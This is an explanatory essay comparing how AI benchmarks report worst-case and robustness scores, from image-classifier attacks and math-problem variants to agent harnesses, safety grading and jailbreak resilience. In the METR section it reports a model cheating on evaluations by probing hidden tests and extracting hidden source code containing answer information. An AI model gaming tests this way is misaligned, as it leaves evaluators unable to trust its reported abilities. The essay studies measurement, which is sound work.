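RobustBench, a leaderboard that began in 2020, ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under attack. The declared space is a limit on how much the attacker can alter an image, such as the usual maximum change of 8/255 to each pixel value on CIFAR-10. A fixed set of four attacks, called AutoAttack, searches for a change to each test image that causes a misclassification, and an image counts as correct only if all four attacks fail. The leaderboard shows this item-level worst-case score beside the accuracy on unaltered images. A classifier trained in the ordinary way scores about 95% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 0% under attack. The leading entry in 2024 scored about 94% and 74%.

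The search is incomplete, so if researchers break an entry with a stronger attack, RobustBench lists the lower score.

WILDS, a collection of datasets that also dates from 2020, uses worst-group scores for some of its datasets. In one, a model decides whether online comments are toxic. The groups combine the identity that a comment mentions, such as a religion or gender, with whether the comment is actually toxic. The designers' baseline model had an average accuracy of 92.2% and a worst-group accuracy of 56.0%. For product reviews, WILDS instead ranks the reviewers by how accurately the model rates their reviews and reports the accuracy at the tenth percentile. That figure wouldn't change if the model did far worse for the lowest tenth of reviewers, but a tail mean would fall.

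HELM, Stanford University's suite for language models, originally had a worst-case measure too. It covered 42 scenarios with up to seven metrics, as *MÖVE* notes, and one of the seven was robustness. HELM altered each item with typing errors, extra spaces and lower-case letters, then gave the model the lower of its scores on the original and altered text. In the first results, from 2022, one model with 530 billion parameters fell from 72.6% to 38.9% on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories. The newer leaderboards for general ability, HELM Lite and HELM Capabilities, rank models by averages and have no robustness column. Gilda and Gilda's weakest-link rankings of those leaderboards compare scenarios, so they don't replace the robustness measure.

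### Three versions of every problem

*UGMathBench* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 5,062 undergraduate mathematics problems from the homework system of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. To discourage cheating, the system gives students different numbers in the same problem. Xu and colleagues kept three versions of each problem and tested 23 models on every version.

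The published scores are the accuracy on each of the three versions, the average of the three, and the "effective accuracy", which is the share of problems a model solves in all three versions. Effective accuracy is an item-level worst-case score. The "reasoning gap" is the average minus the effective accuracy.

| Model | Average of three versions | Lowest single version | Correct on all three | Gap |
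|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 68.0% | 67.95% | 56.3% | 11.7 points |
| GPT-4o | 60.4% | 59.9% | 49.9% | 10.4 points |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 37.6% | 37.1% | 24.3% | 13.3 points |
| Mistral-7B | 10.6% | 10.2% | 4.4% | 6.1 points |
| DeepSeek-MOE-16B | 5.8% | 5.6% | 2.0% | 3.9 points |

These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't indicate what current models can do, but they do show how much the choice of minimum matters. The worst-configuration score of o1-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model at the time, is 0.05 points below its average, while its item-level score is 11.7 points below. The versions differ only in randomly chosen numbers, so none is harder than the others overall, and the lowest of the three averages is almost uninformative.

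DeepSeek-MOE-16B has the smallest gap of all 23 models because it solves so few problems. Xu and colleagues therefore also divide the gap by the effective accuracy, which gives 21% for o1-mini and 197% for DeepSeek-MOE-16B. The relative gap used so far is the same gap divided by the higher score, so it can't exceed 100%. It is 17% for o1-mini and 66% for DeepSeek-MOE-16B.

o1-mini fails mostly on problems it can't solve in any version. If it had failed at random on 32% of all versions, it would have solved all three versions of only 31% of the problems, not 56%. Xu and colleagues looked at 100 problems it had failed at least once and found that it had failed all three versions of 56. Its gap comes from the other 44, which it could solve with some numbers but not others.

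The gap between average and effective accuracy measures reliability, which users care about, but it can't separate careless arithmetic from a lack of understanding. Xu and colleagues go too far when they say that effective accuracy measures "true reasoning" because a model that solves a problem by proper reasoning should solve every version. The most common errors in their sample were mistakes in calculation, some of which occurred because o1-mini had shortened its working. A student who understands a method can make the same kind of mistake. On 100 problems that Xu and colleagues checked in the homework records, students averaged 56.5% on the first attempt and 96.1% on the last.

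Of the 300 versions in the error sample, 19 were faulty. Some referred to a variable that only an earlier problem had defined. Xu and colleagues estimate that faulty questions make up about 2.7% of the benchmark. A problem that is faulty in one version widens the gap between average and effective accuracy, while a problem that is faulty in all three lowers both equally and leaves the gap unchanged.

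Training on leaked questions might also widen the gap, since a model could memorise one version's answers. Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on part of one version, and the gap rose from 3.4 points with 5% of that version in the training data to 4.6 points with 20%. This is weak evidence because it comes from one small model. It also covers only leaks of a single version, but all three have been published with their answers, and a model trained on all three could score highly with hardly any gap. Xu and colleagues plan to release new versions once the leading open models come close to full marks, which would make the test useful again for a while.

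### DynaMath and the suites that followed it

DynaMath, from 2024, applies the same idea to mathematics problems with pictures. It contains 501 problems written as short computer programs, each of which can draw a new graph or diagram and change the numbers or wording. It tested 14 models on ten versions of each problem, 5,010 questions in all. Its "worst-case accuracy" is the share of problems a model solves in all ten versions. It measures the gap between worst-case and average accuracy by dividing the first by the second, which gives the retained share.

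GPT-4o averaged about 64% and answered about 35% of questions correctly in all ten versions, so its retained share was roughly 54%. Its retained share on UGMathBench was 83%, with a similar average of 60%. Ten versions give a model more chances to fail than UGMathBench's three, and reading a diagram adds a source of error that text problems don't have. The published averages can't show how much of the difference comes from each.

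Model developers still use DynaMath, but they don't all report the same metric. *AndesVL Technical Report* (2025) reports worst-case accuracy as a sign of how reliably a model reasons, while *Simple Vision-Language Math Reasoning via Rendered Text* (2025) reports "DynaMath Avg". For a model like GPT-4o, the two figures would be almost 30 points apart. Listing both in one table as "DynaMath" would therefore make the models in the second report look far better than those in the first.

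*Sci-Rho* (2026) extends the approach to physics, chemistry, biology and computer science, in several languages. It uses DynaMath's average and worst-case accuracy and adds a worst-case score for solution steps. The step scores compare a model's working with a reference solution. Precision falls if the model adds wrong steps, recall falls if it leaves out necessary ones, and the F1 score combines the two. The worst-case F1 score can reveal a model that always reaches the right final answer but sometimes uses faulty steps, which DynaMath's measure would count as a complete success.

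### The lowest score in IDP-Bench

*IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) varies the wording of its questions instead of the numbers in them. It tests whether language models understand that one person's data can reveal things about other people, as when somebody posts a group photo. Each of its 97 scenarios comes with nine questions, such as who is sending the data, who else it concerns and whether sharing it would be appropriate. Hussain and colleagues wrote five phrasings of each question, giving 45 combinations of question and phrasing. They tested eight open-weight models and had two language models mark the replies.

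The main results are averages over the five phrasings. An appendix adds each model's minimum, described as the lowest accuracy on any single combination of question and phrasing. With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, the minimums range from 3.7% for Qwen2.5-1.5B to 65.1% for Llama-3.1-70B. The average accuracies of these two models in the same table are 49.7% and 81.0%, respectively.

The published figures don't quite match that description. Qwen2.5-1.5B's minimum of 3.7% is also its average over all five phrasings of one question, which asks whether the data belong to several people. Qwen2.5-7B's minimum of 47.6% is also its average over the phrasings of another question. The lowest score for any single phrasing can equal a question's average only if all phrasings of that question scored the same, which is unlikely to happen repeatedly. Hussain and colleagues probably averaged over the phrasings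 first and then took the lowest of the nine questions' averages. In that case, the published minimum is a worst-group score with questions as the groups, and some single phrasings may have scored lower. The table then doesn't show how much the phrasing matters.

The minimum also depends on the judge. When Llama-3.1-70B replaced the first judge, Qwen2.5-7B's minimum rose from 47.6% to 60.4% and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 59.4% to 54.6%, which reversed their order. No model's overall accuracy changed by more than three points. Qwen2.5-7B's lowest-scoring question also changed, from an open question about what information a scenario would reveal about other people to the question about appropriate sharing. This happened because Llama-3.1-70B marked the open question more leniently than the first judge did. The two judges disagreed on that question in 13.4% of cases.

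The right answer to the question about shared ownership is always "yes", and the right answer to the question about appropriate sharing is always "no", so a model that tends to answer "no" will fail the first and do well on the second without understanding either. In a smaller trial on 17 scenarios written by a different model, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0% on shared ownership and 100% on appropriate sharing. Its minimum of 3.7% may therefore reflect a tendency to answer "no" more than a specific gap in its understanding of privacy. Scenarios in which the data belong to one person and sharing them is harmless would distinguish between these explanations.

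### Stress tests that end in an average

Some evaluations test models under difficult conditions and then publish an average. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested leading commercial models on medical questions that come with images, mostly from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA). Five of their stress tests count towards a robustness score:

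1. Remove the images from all questions and measure how far accuracy falls.
2. Remove the images from 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without them, and measure how far accuracy stays above chance.
3. Shuffle the answer options.
4. Replace the wrong options with irrelevant ones or with "Unknown".
5. Replace the image with one that makes a different option correct.

Each test produces a fragility value between 0 and 1. Subtracting it from 1 gives the robustness on that test, and the overall score *R* is the plain mean:

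$$R = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}(1-f_i).$$

On the fifth test, for example, GPT-5 fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, so its fragility is 0.32 and its robustness is 0.68. The published accuracies and formulas give the following results for five of the models.

| Model | NEJM accuracy | Mean of the five tests | Lowest of the five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| o3 | 80.9% | 0.85 | 0.76 |
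| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| o4-mini | 75.9% | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The means of o3 and o4-mini are nearly equal, but their lowest scores differ by ten points. Both models scored lowest on the test with substituted images, where o4-mini lost 34 points of accuracy and o3 lost 24. The mean doesn't show this difference, which would matter to a hospital worried about models ignoring the image. Gu and colleagues publish the accuracies for every test, so readers can work out the minimum themselves.

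Even the minimum would be hard to interpret here, because the first two tests conflict. A model loses marks on the first if its accuracy drops without the image, and on the second if it still answers correctly without it. GPT-4o often refused to answer when the image was missing, which was reasonable. Its accuracy on the NEJM questions fell by almost 30 points, the largest drop of any model, so it lost marks on the first test. On the second test it scored 3.4%, well below chance, and received full marks for robustness.

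GPT-4o also received full marks on the fifth test because its accuracy rose from 36.7% to 41.7% when the images changed. GPT-5 was still more than 41.7% accurate after its large drop. A score based only on drops favours models with low initial accuracy, as the absolute gap does.

Some of the drops are also small in absolute terms. Only the runs without images count in the third test, where GPT-5 fell from 37.7% to 32.0% when the options were shuffled, a drop of ten questions out of 175. With the images in place, shuffling raised its score by eight questions, but the robustness score doesn't include that rise. Gu and colleagues think chance may explain part of the rise, and it could equally explain part of the fall.

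*MÖVE*, the benchmark for the German public sector, ranks 39 models on ten German-language datasets. Its designers examined the effect of the prompt in a separate check of the benchmark. On the similarity measure described earlier, the difference between the best and worst of three prompts was a little under a quarter of the difference between the best and worst models. This is an average over 15 models, so an unfavourable prompt could have lowered one model's score by much more. The designers update the public results as the benchmark develops, and models added later will need the same check.

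### The suites side by side

| Suite | Declared space | Published minimum | Is an ordinary score beside it? | Results since the first publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBench | Image changes within a fixed limit, searched by four attacks | Item-level | Yes, accuracy on unaltered images | Public leaderboard |
| WILDS | Groups fixed for each dataset | Worst-group or tenth percentile, depending on the dataset | Yes, the average | Public leaderboard |
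| HELM (2022) | Original text and a lightly altered copy | Item-level | Yes | HELM Lite and HELM Capabilities dropped the measure |
| DynaMath | Ten generated versions of 501 problems | Item-level | Yes, the average, though developers may quote only one of the two | Developers and *Sci-Rho* still use its measures |
| UGMathBench | Three versions of 5,062 problems | Item-level | Yes, the average | More versions planned |
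| IDP-Bench | Nine questions in five phrasings, on 97 scenarios | Apparently the lowest question average | In the appendix; the main text has averages only | One set of results, June 2026 |
| MÖVE | Three prompts, on 15 models | Average effect of the prompt instead | Not applicable | Continuously updated |
| Medical stress tests | Five kinds of change | Mean of five tests instead | Accuracy is listed separately | One set of results, September 2025 |

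RobustBench comes closest to the practice described earlier. It fixes the space and the search method in advance, shows the ordinary score next to the minimum, and corrects the minimum when someone finds a worse case. But its rules suit small changes to images, and nobody has an equally simple limit for changes to language. Among the tests of language models, UGMathBench and DynaMath are the most complete, but both start from an average over generated versions. Neither can show whether the published wording of a well-known benchmark inflates a model's score, which BenchDrift is meant to test.

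### Why the gaps can't be compared

The same results can produce very different gaps. On UGMathBench, o1-mini's average is 0.05 points above its worst single version and 11.7 points above its item-level score, called effective accuracy. The second gap is 17% of the average or 21% of the effective accuracy. DynaMath's formula would convert it to a retained share of 83%, where higher is better. Two reports could therefore list robustness as 21% and 83% for the same performance.

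The worst-case score also depends on how many versions of each item are tested. On UGMathBench, o1-mini solves 68% of the problems when tested on one version of each, and 56% when it must solve all three. The failures in the error sample suggest that it would solve about 61% with two versions. HELM's old measure compared two texts per item, while each RobustBench attack can try thousands of changes to a single image.

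Suites also differ in what the model must do when a test item changes. HELM's typing errors leave the problem the same, so a capable reader should hardly notice them. New numbers in a mathematics problem require a new calculation, and a new diagram must be read again. In RobustBench, an adversary picks the most harmful change, while UGMathBench draws its numbers at random. A ten-point gap would be alarming if the changes were only extra spaces, but quite ordinary for a set of long calculations.

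HELM and RobustBench subtract the worst-case score from the score on the original items, while UGMathBench and DynaMath subtract it from the mean over all versions. The latter gap is *M* − *W* rather than *H* − *W*, and it leaves out any advantage that the original items gave the model.

An evaluator with item-level results can remove some of these differences. For each DynaMath problem, the formula for drawing *k* variants at random gives the chance that three versions drawn from its ten would all be correct. The evaluator can average these chances over the 501 problems to get a three-version score, then subtract it from the average accuracy, as UGMathBench does. The two gaps would then use the same number of versions, the same starting point and the same kind of minimum. They would still measure different abilities, since UGMathBench tests undergraduate mathematics in text and DynaMath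 tests problems with pictures.

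## How agent benchmarks report worst cases

An agent completes a task in many steps, such as asking a customer for an order number, looking up the order and issuing a refund. Each step depends on the earlier ones, so a single different word can make two runs of the same task diverge. Tools can also fail, and the harness controls some behavior, such as whether to retry a failed call. An evaluator who wants a worst-case score has to decide which of these to vary.

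Most agent benchmarks report only an average. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* compares seven benchmarks, including SWE-bench, and finds that only τ-bench measures whether an agent succeeds repeatedly.

### Success on all *k* runs

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A language model plays the customer and follows instructions that the agent can't see, for example to return a water bottle and exchange an office chair. The agent must follow a written company policy and can read and change a database. A run succeeds if the database ends in the one correct state and the agent has given the customer all the necessary information.

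Yao and colleagues distinguish two measures. For a given task, pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. Both are then averages over tasks. If an agent has an independent 80% chance of success on every run, four runs give

$$\text{pass@}4 = 1-0.2^4 \approx 99.8\%, \qquad \text{pass}^4 = 0.8^4 \approx 41\%.$$

The 99.8% is useful to a programmer who can generate four solutions and keep one that passes the tests. A shop that uses an agent to issue refunds can't choose among several attempts after the fact, so it needs to know how often the agent succeeds on every attempt at the same task.

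An evaluator can estimate pass^k from *n* runs of each task by using the earlier formula for drawing *k* variants at random and treating each run as a variant. A task with six successes in eight runs contributes 15/70, or 0.21, to pass^4. If *k* equals *n*, pass^k is the share of tasks with no failures, which is an item-level worst-case score over runs instead of configurations.

GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, succeeded on about 61% of retail runs, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, with independent runs, pass^8 would have been about 2%. The model therefore solved some tasks almost every time and failed others often.

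### What pass^k leaves out

Repeated runs of a τ-bench task use the same policy and database behaviour, and only the sampled messages of the agent and the simulated customer vary. pass^k therefore covers some changes in how the customer words a request, but the benchmark doesn't fix those wordings in advance. pass^k doesn't cover failing tools, renamed database fields, hostile customers or a different harness. It also falls as *k* rises, so one agent's pass^4 can't be compared with another's pass^8.

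The choice of harness may matter as much as the choice of model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports a trial of three models on 15 retail tasks, using each of the four agent harnesses supplied with τ-bench. GPT-4o's success rate ranged from 40.0% to 66.7% across the harnesses, a difference of four tasks. It tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one harness and came last in another. But when the researchers repeated one model-harness combination, its score rose from 73.3% to 86.7%, so much of the variation could be chance.

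Faulty tasks also distort pass^k. An earlier audit found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Five of the 115 retail tasks count as solved if the agent does nothing, because they require no change to the database and no particular answer. An agent that never acted would therefore have a pass^k of 4.3% on the retail tasks for every *k*, with no drop between one run and eight.

### Seeded faults in ComtradeBench

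*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* audits and revises ComtradeBench, an existing benchmark whose difficulty comes from its tools. The agent must download trade records page by page from a simulated service, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit the cleaned data. The service injects faults such as duplicate records, temporary errors and pages whose contents shift between requests. A random seed determines the data and the faults, so another evaluator can recreate the same conditions.

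In the original version, the harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Two leading models each scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The scorer also checked the form of a submission instead of its contents, so invented records got the same mark as correct ones. The designers then moved the decisions from the harness to the model and compared each submission with the true records using the F1 score, which penalises both missing and wrong records.

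The evaluation included 50 runs of each of eight models, with ten seeds on each of five tasks. The tail mean in the table is the average of the worst 20% of runs.

| Model | Mean | Lowest run | Tail mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.974 | 0.824 | 0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.943 | 0.800 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 | 0.930 | 0.000 | 0.72 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.924 | 0.787 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.805 | 0.000 | 0.32 |
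| GPT-4o-mini | 0.610 | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.00 |

GPT-4o ranks fifth by mean score but has a minimum of zero, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, never scored below 0.787. GPT-4o scored zero on six of its ten runs of the duplicates task. The designers ran that task 30 more times to find out why. In every run, GPT-4o began by asking for page 0 of a service whose pages start at 1. In 14 runs, it then tried page 1 and solved the task. In the other 16, it kept repeating the rejected request and finally submitted no data.

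The failure is real and repeatable, but it is unrelated to duplicates, the fault the task was meant to test. The service also labelled the error as retryable, which may have encouraged the repetition. A clearer error message might have raised GPT-4o's minimum without changing the model.

GPT-5's minimum is much weaker evidence because it comes from a single run out of 50. If that run had scored 0.81, like GPT-5's three other imperfect runs on the same task, GPT-5's tail mean would have been 0.80, the same as Claude Haiku 4.5's. GPT-5 also scored at least 0.9 on 72% of its runs, compared with 60% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Fifty runs per model are too few to show that GPT-5 collapses more often.

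The designers call the difference between the mean and the minimum the "reliability gap", and GPT-5's is 0.930. Another passage defines the term as a "static mean" minus the lowest score at the hardest difficulty level, so readers need to check which definition a figure uses. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B failed every run, so their mean and minimum are the same.

The minimums also depend on the exclusion of a sixth task. It required 750 rows in one submission, and limits on reply length capped the best possible score at 0.26 or 0.46, depending on the model. Claude Fable 5's lowest score on it was 0.011, which would have replaced 0.824 as its minimum. Excluding the task is reasonable because no model could complete it, and the designers publish its scores, but evaluators should look for such tasks before they fix the test space.

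### A preregistered result that depended on the scorer

ComtradeBench also preregistered a prediction that faults which intensify as the agent makes progress would do more harm than constant faults of the same average intensity. The first experiment departed from the plan and found no effect in any of three models. It was unlikely to find one, because the models' only relevant decision was whether to retry or skip a faulty page, and none of them skipped a page in 120 runs.

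A second experiment followed the plan. Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no clear effect, but GPT-5 scored 0.011 lower when the faults intensified (95% interval 0.002 to 0.023). Under the plan, an effect in one frontier reasoning model counted as confirmation.

But the plan had specified the original scorer. When the designers compared the same submissions with the true records, GPT-5's difference between the two kinds of fault disappeared, because its data were equally correct under both. Preregistration kept the designers from choosing a convenient scorer afterwards, but it also committed them to a faulty one. They reported both results. An evaluator can avoid this problem by running the scorer on a correct, an empty and an invented submission before freezing the declaration.

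### Clean and altered tasks in AgentPerturb

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) alters tasks from two existing benchmarks, whereas a seeded benchmark like ComtradeBench has no ordinary version with a well-known headline score. It takes 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, which covers work in banking, consulting and corporate law, and 25 from Toolathlon, which covers tasks in common software applications. Each task has 12 altered versions.

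Each alteration affects either the user's request, the written procedure, the conversation history or the tool descriptions. It removes necessary information, adds irrelevant information or makes something incorrect. Language models wrote and checked the alterations. If information is missing, the right response may be to ask a simulated user, who then supplies it.

In one banking task, the agent must calculate how much value an acquisition creates. The alteration removes the buyer's valuation multiple from the notes, but the number still appears in a slide deck the agent can open. The agent did not look it up or ask for it, and answered $2,097.0 million instead of $5,871.6 million.

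All ten models did worse on the altered tasks. The average score fell 15.3 points on APEX-Agents, from 70.3 to 55.0 (a relative loss of 21.8%), and 6.6 points on Toolathlon, from 25.0 to 18.4 (a relative loss of 26.4%). The benchmarks also score differently, since only APEX-Agents gives partial credit.

| Model and benchmark | Clean score | Average altered score | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
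| Hunyuan-3-High, APEX-Agents | 64.0 | 54.1 | 15.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max, APEX-Agents | 64.0 | 36.4 | 43.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, Toolathlon | 32.0 | 28.3 | 11.6% |
| Kimi-K3, Toolathlon | 32.0 | 23.0 | 28.1% |

Models with the same clean score lost very different amounts, so a buyer could not have chosen between them using the clean score alone. But the individual losses are uncertain because each model attempted each clean task only once. A clean Toolathlon score of 32.0 means eight successes out of 25. If two of those were lucky, the score would fall by a quarter on average in a rerun, even with no alterations. The average losses are more reliable because such luck should partly cancel out over ten models. Repeated runs of the clean tasks would show how much of each loss is due to chance.

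Xu and colleagues publish averages over the 12 kinds of alteration but no minimum for any model. The lowest of 12 scores can't be higher than their average, so Qwen3.8-Max's worst-configuration score on APEX-Agents is at most 36.4 and could be far lower. For five of the models, they also publish the average effect of each kind of alteration. Missing information in the user's request did by far the most damage on Toolathlon, while incorrect procedures did the most on APEX-Agents, though only slightly more than several other kinds. A test space taken from one benchmark could therefore miss the main weakness on the other.

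A small alteration can also do more damage than a large one. When Xu and colleagues changed the tools available to Hunyuan-3-High, a false description of a tool lowered the model's success rate by 21.1 points, while removing a tool lowered it by 5.3. A missing tool is easy to notice, but a tool with a false description runs without an error. The comparison used only 19 altered tasks of each kind, and the tasks differed between the two kinds. Still, it suggests that limiting the size of a change, as RobustBench does for images, doesn't limit the harm to an agent.

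### How the Princeton study defines robustness

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University measured reliability more broadly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). Their twelve metrics cover consistency between runs, robustness, safety, and whether an agent can predict its own failures. They tested 15 models on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and on the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that passed the earlier audit. They conclude that two years of rising accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability.

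Robustness here is the retained share, meaning accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. It is calculated separately for tool faults, for changes in data formats and tool interfaces, and for five rewordings of each task, and the three results are then averaged. An agent that keeps all its accuracy under faults and format changes but only 70% under rewording gets 0.90, although its worst result is 0.70. Most models were close to the maximum for faults and format changes but varied widely in their robustness to rewording, so it is more useful to look at the three results separately.

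The limit of 1 also makes the average slightly too low. Suppose changed conditions have no real effect on an agent, but chance produces ratios of 0.9 in one test and 1.1 in another. The limit lowers the 1.1 to 1, so the average is 0.95 instead of 1.

An agent can also score high on consistency without ever succeeding. For a task with success rate *p*, the study's measure of outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)², so an agent that always fails gets a perfect 1, even though its pass^k would be zero.

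Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters. But their safety score is also an average: 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity. An agent that caused the most serious kind of harm in 1% of tasks would score 0.99. Their separate counts of violations by severity are more useful to someone who cannot accept even one such failure.

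### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that an agent must work out without instructions. Its score compares the number of actions the agent needs with a human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for that model, OpenAI's flagship, on two harnesses and at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
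|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize leads with two figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, each the best result on its harness, but they come from different effort levels. At maximum effort, changing only the harness changes the score by 35.9 points.

The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. OpenAI had already tested these two features on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's hidden reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too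 long. With both features on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but its argument that customers use these settings is reasonable. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a way to compare companies' models through the same simple interface. Buyers who will use OpenAI's settings can rely more on the Provider Adapter results, but comparing companies requires the Standard ones. ARC Prize now plans to publish both, clearly labelled. Much of the early coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a score from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's launch report made the same comparison.

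An evaluator who started from the 99.9% configuration and changed one setting at a time would miss the lowest score in the table, 17.5%, which appears only when both the effort and the harness change. Changing only the effort gives a minimum of 96.7%, and changing only the harness gives 54.8%.

### How to count a run in which the model cheats

METR, which tests leading AI models, measures their abilities by time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR (2026) warns that GPT-5.6 Sol's result depends heavily on how METR detects and treats cheating. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested on the same harness. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the model sometimes used intermediate submissions to reveal hidden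 tests, and once extracted hidden source code that contained information about the expected answer.

METR usually counts such runs as failures, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gives about 270 hours, according to The Decoder. The 270-hour figure is not a usable estimate, because METR considers its tests unreliable above 16 hours. Only five of its 228 tasks are designed to take a person that long, so a few results can change the estimate greatly.

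A flagged run doesn't show whether the model could have completed the task honestly. The two counting rules therefore set limits on the model's honest score, the lower by assuming it would have failed every flagged task and the upper by assuming it would have solved them all. The lower figure is the safer one for planning to use the model for honest work. Flagged runs are harder to dismiss when assessing what a dangerous model might achieve, because finding a way around the rules is also an ability.

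Even the 11.3-hour figure is cautious only if METR caught nearly all the cheating, because any cheating run it missed still counts as a success. The public account is also not fully independent, because METR discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve it before publication.

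## How safety tests and official guidance treat worst cases

Most of the tests described so far measure something users want, so the worst case is the lowest score. Safety tests often measure a harmful capability, such as a model's ability to help someone build a biological weapon, so the worst case is the highest score the evaluator can obtain.

### Highest capability, lowest protection

Elicitation means drawing out as much of a model's ability as possible. The evaluator may improve the prompt, add tools, allow more computing time or use a version of the model that doesn't refuse. If *E* is the declared set of such configurations and *a(c)* is the average score under configuration *c*, the worst-case capability is

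$$\max_{c \in E}\ a(c).$$

A safeguard, such as a trained refusal or a filter that blocks dangerous replies, has its worst case at the lowest level of protection. Let *A_B* be the set of attacks that someone can try within a budget *B*, and let *s(r, a)* be 1 if the system withstands attack *a* on harmful request *r*, and 0 otherwise. Over *n* requests, the protection is

$$P(B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r}\ \min_{a \in A_B} s(r,a).$$

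This is the item-level worst-case score with attacks in place of configurations. A larger budget that includes all the earlier attacks cannot raise the score.

A model's capabilities and its safeguards need separate tests. A model that refuses a question about weapons scores zero on it, whether or not it knows the answer. If a model scores 20% with its refusals and 65% without them, the 65% is the better estimate of what it could do for someone who gets past the safeguards. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a test of covert influence campaigns run on a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training. The variant outperformed Claude Opus 5 and came just behind Claude Mythos 5.1.

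In both kinds of test, an incomplete search can miss the highest capability or the most damaging attack and so make a system look safer than it is. Developers have an incentive to draw out a system's best performance on ordinary benchmarks, but here they have the opposite incentive, because weak elicitation produces a more reassuring result. A declaration for a hazard test should therefore set a minimum effort as well as a budget.

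### How AILuminate grades a system

AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry and academic association. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which tests chatbots on 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, hate, privacy and advice on suicide. Each test is a single prompt and a single reply. MLCommons publishes one set of prompts for practice and keeps another hidden for official results.

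A judging program marks each reply as violating or not violating the benchmark's rules. The share of violating replies, *S*, then determines one of five grades. Except for the top grade, the limits depend on the share for a reference system, *S*_ref:

| Grade | Condition | Violating replies if the reference system has 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | *S* at most 0.1% | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | *S* at most half of *S*_ref | At most 10% |
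| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times *S*_ref | Between 10% and 30% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to below 3 times *S*_ref | From 30% to below 60% |
| Poor | At least 3 times *S*_ref | At least 60% |

The 20% is an invented figure. A grade of Good means "similar to the reference system", so a system graded Good could still give many dangerous replies. If MLCommons chose a safer reference with 10% violating replies, a system with 20% would fall from Good to Fair without any change in its behaviour.

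MLCommons bases its overall grade on an average over all hazards. It also grades each hazard separately, so readers can find the lowest grade themselves.

### The drop under attack

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a system's safeguards. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, present a draft benchmark, version 0.5, that measures how much protection a system loses to jailbreaks. They took 1,200 prompts from AILuminate's practice set and applied every attack tactic in the test to every prompt. The same judge marked the replies to the original and altered prompts. The "Resilience Gap" is

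$$\text{Resilience Gap} = \text{safe rate on ordinary prompts} - \text{safe rate under attack}.$$

The average safe rate across 39 text systems fell from 79.89% to 60.07% under attack, and every system did worse. Four kept their grade, 29 dropped one grade and six dropped two. In a smaller trial that used only two attack tactics, the average safe rate across five systems that also read images fell from 83.25% to 57.98%.

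| Hazard (text systems) | Ordinary prompts | Under attack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 88.90% | 63.19% | 25.71 points |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 79.90% | 56.38% | 23.51 points |
| Suicide and self-harm | 73.92% | 58.67% | 15.25 points |
| Sexual content | 59.28% | 52.87% | 6.41 points |
| All 12 hazards | 79.89% | 60.07% | 19.81 points |

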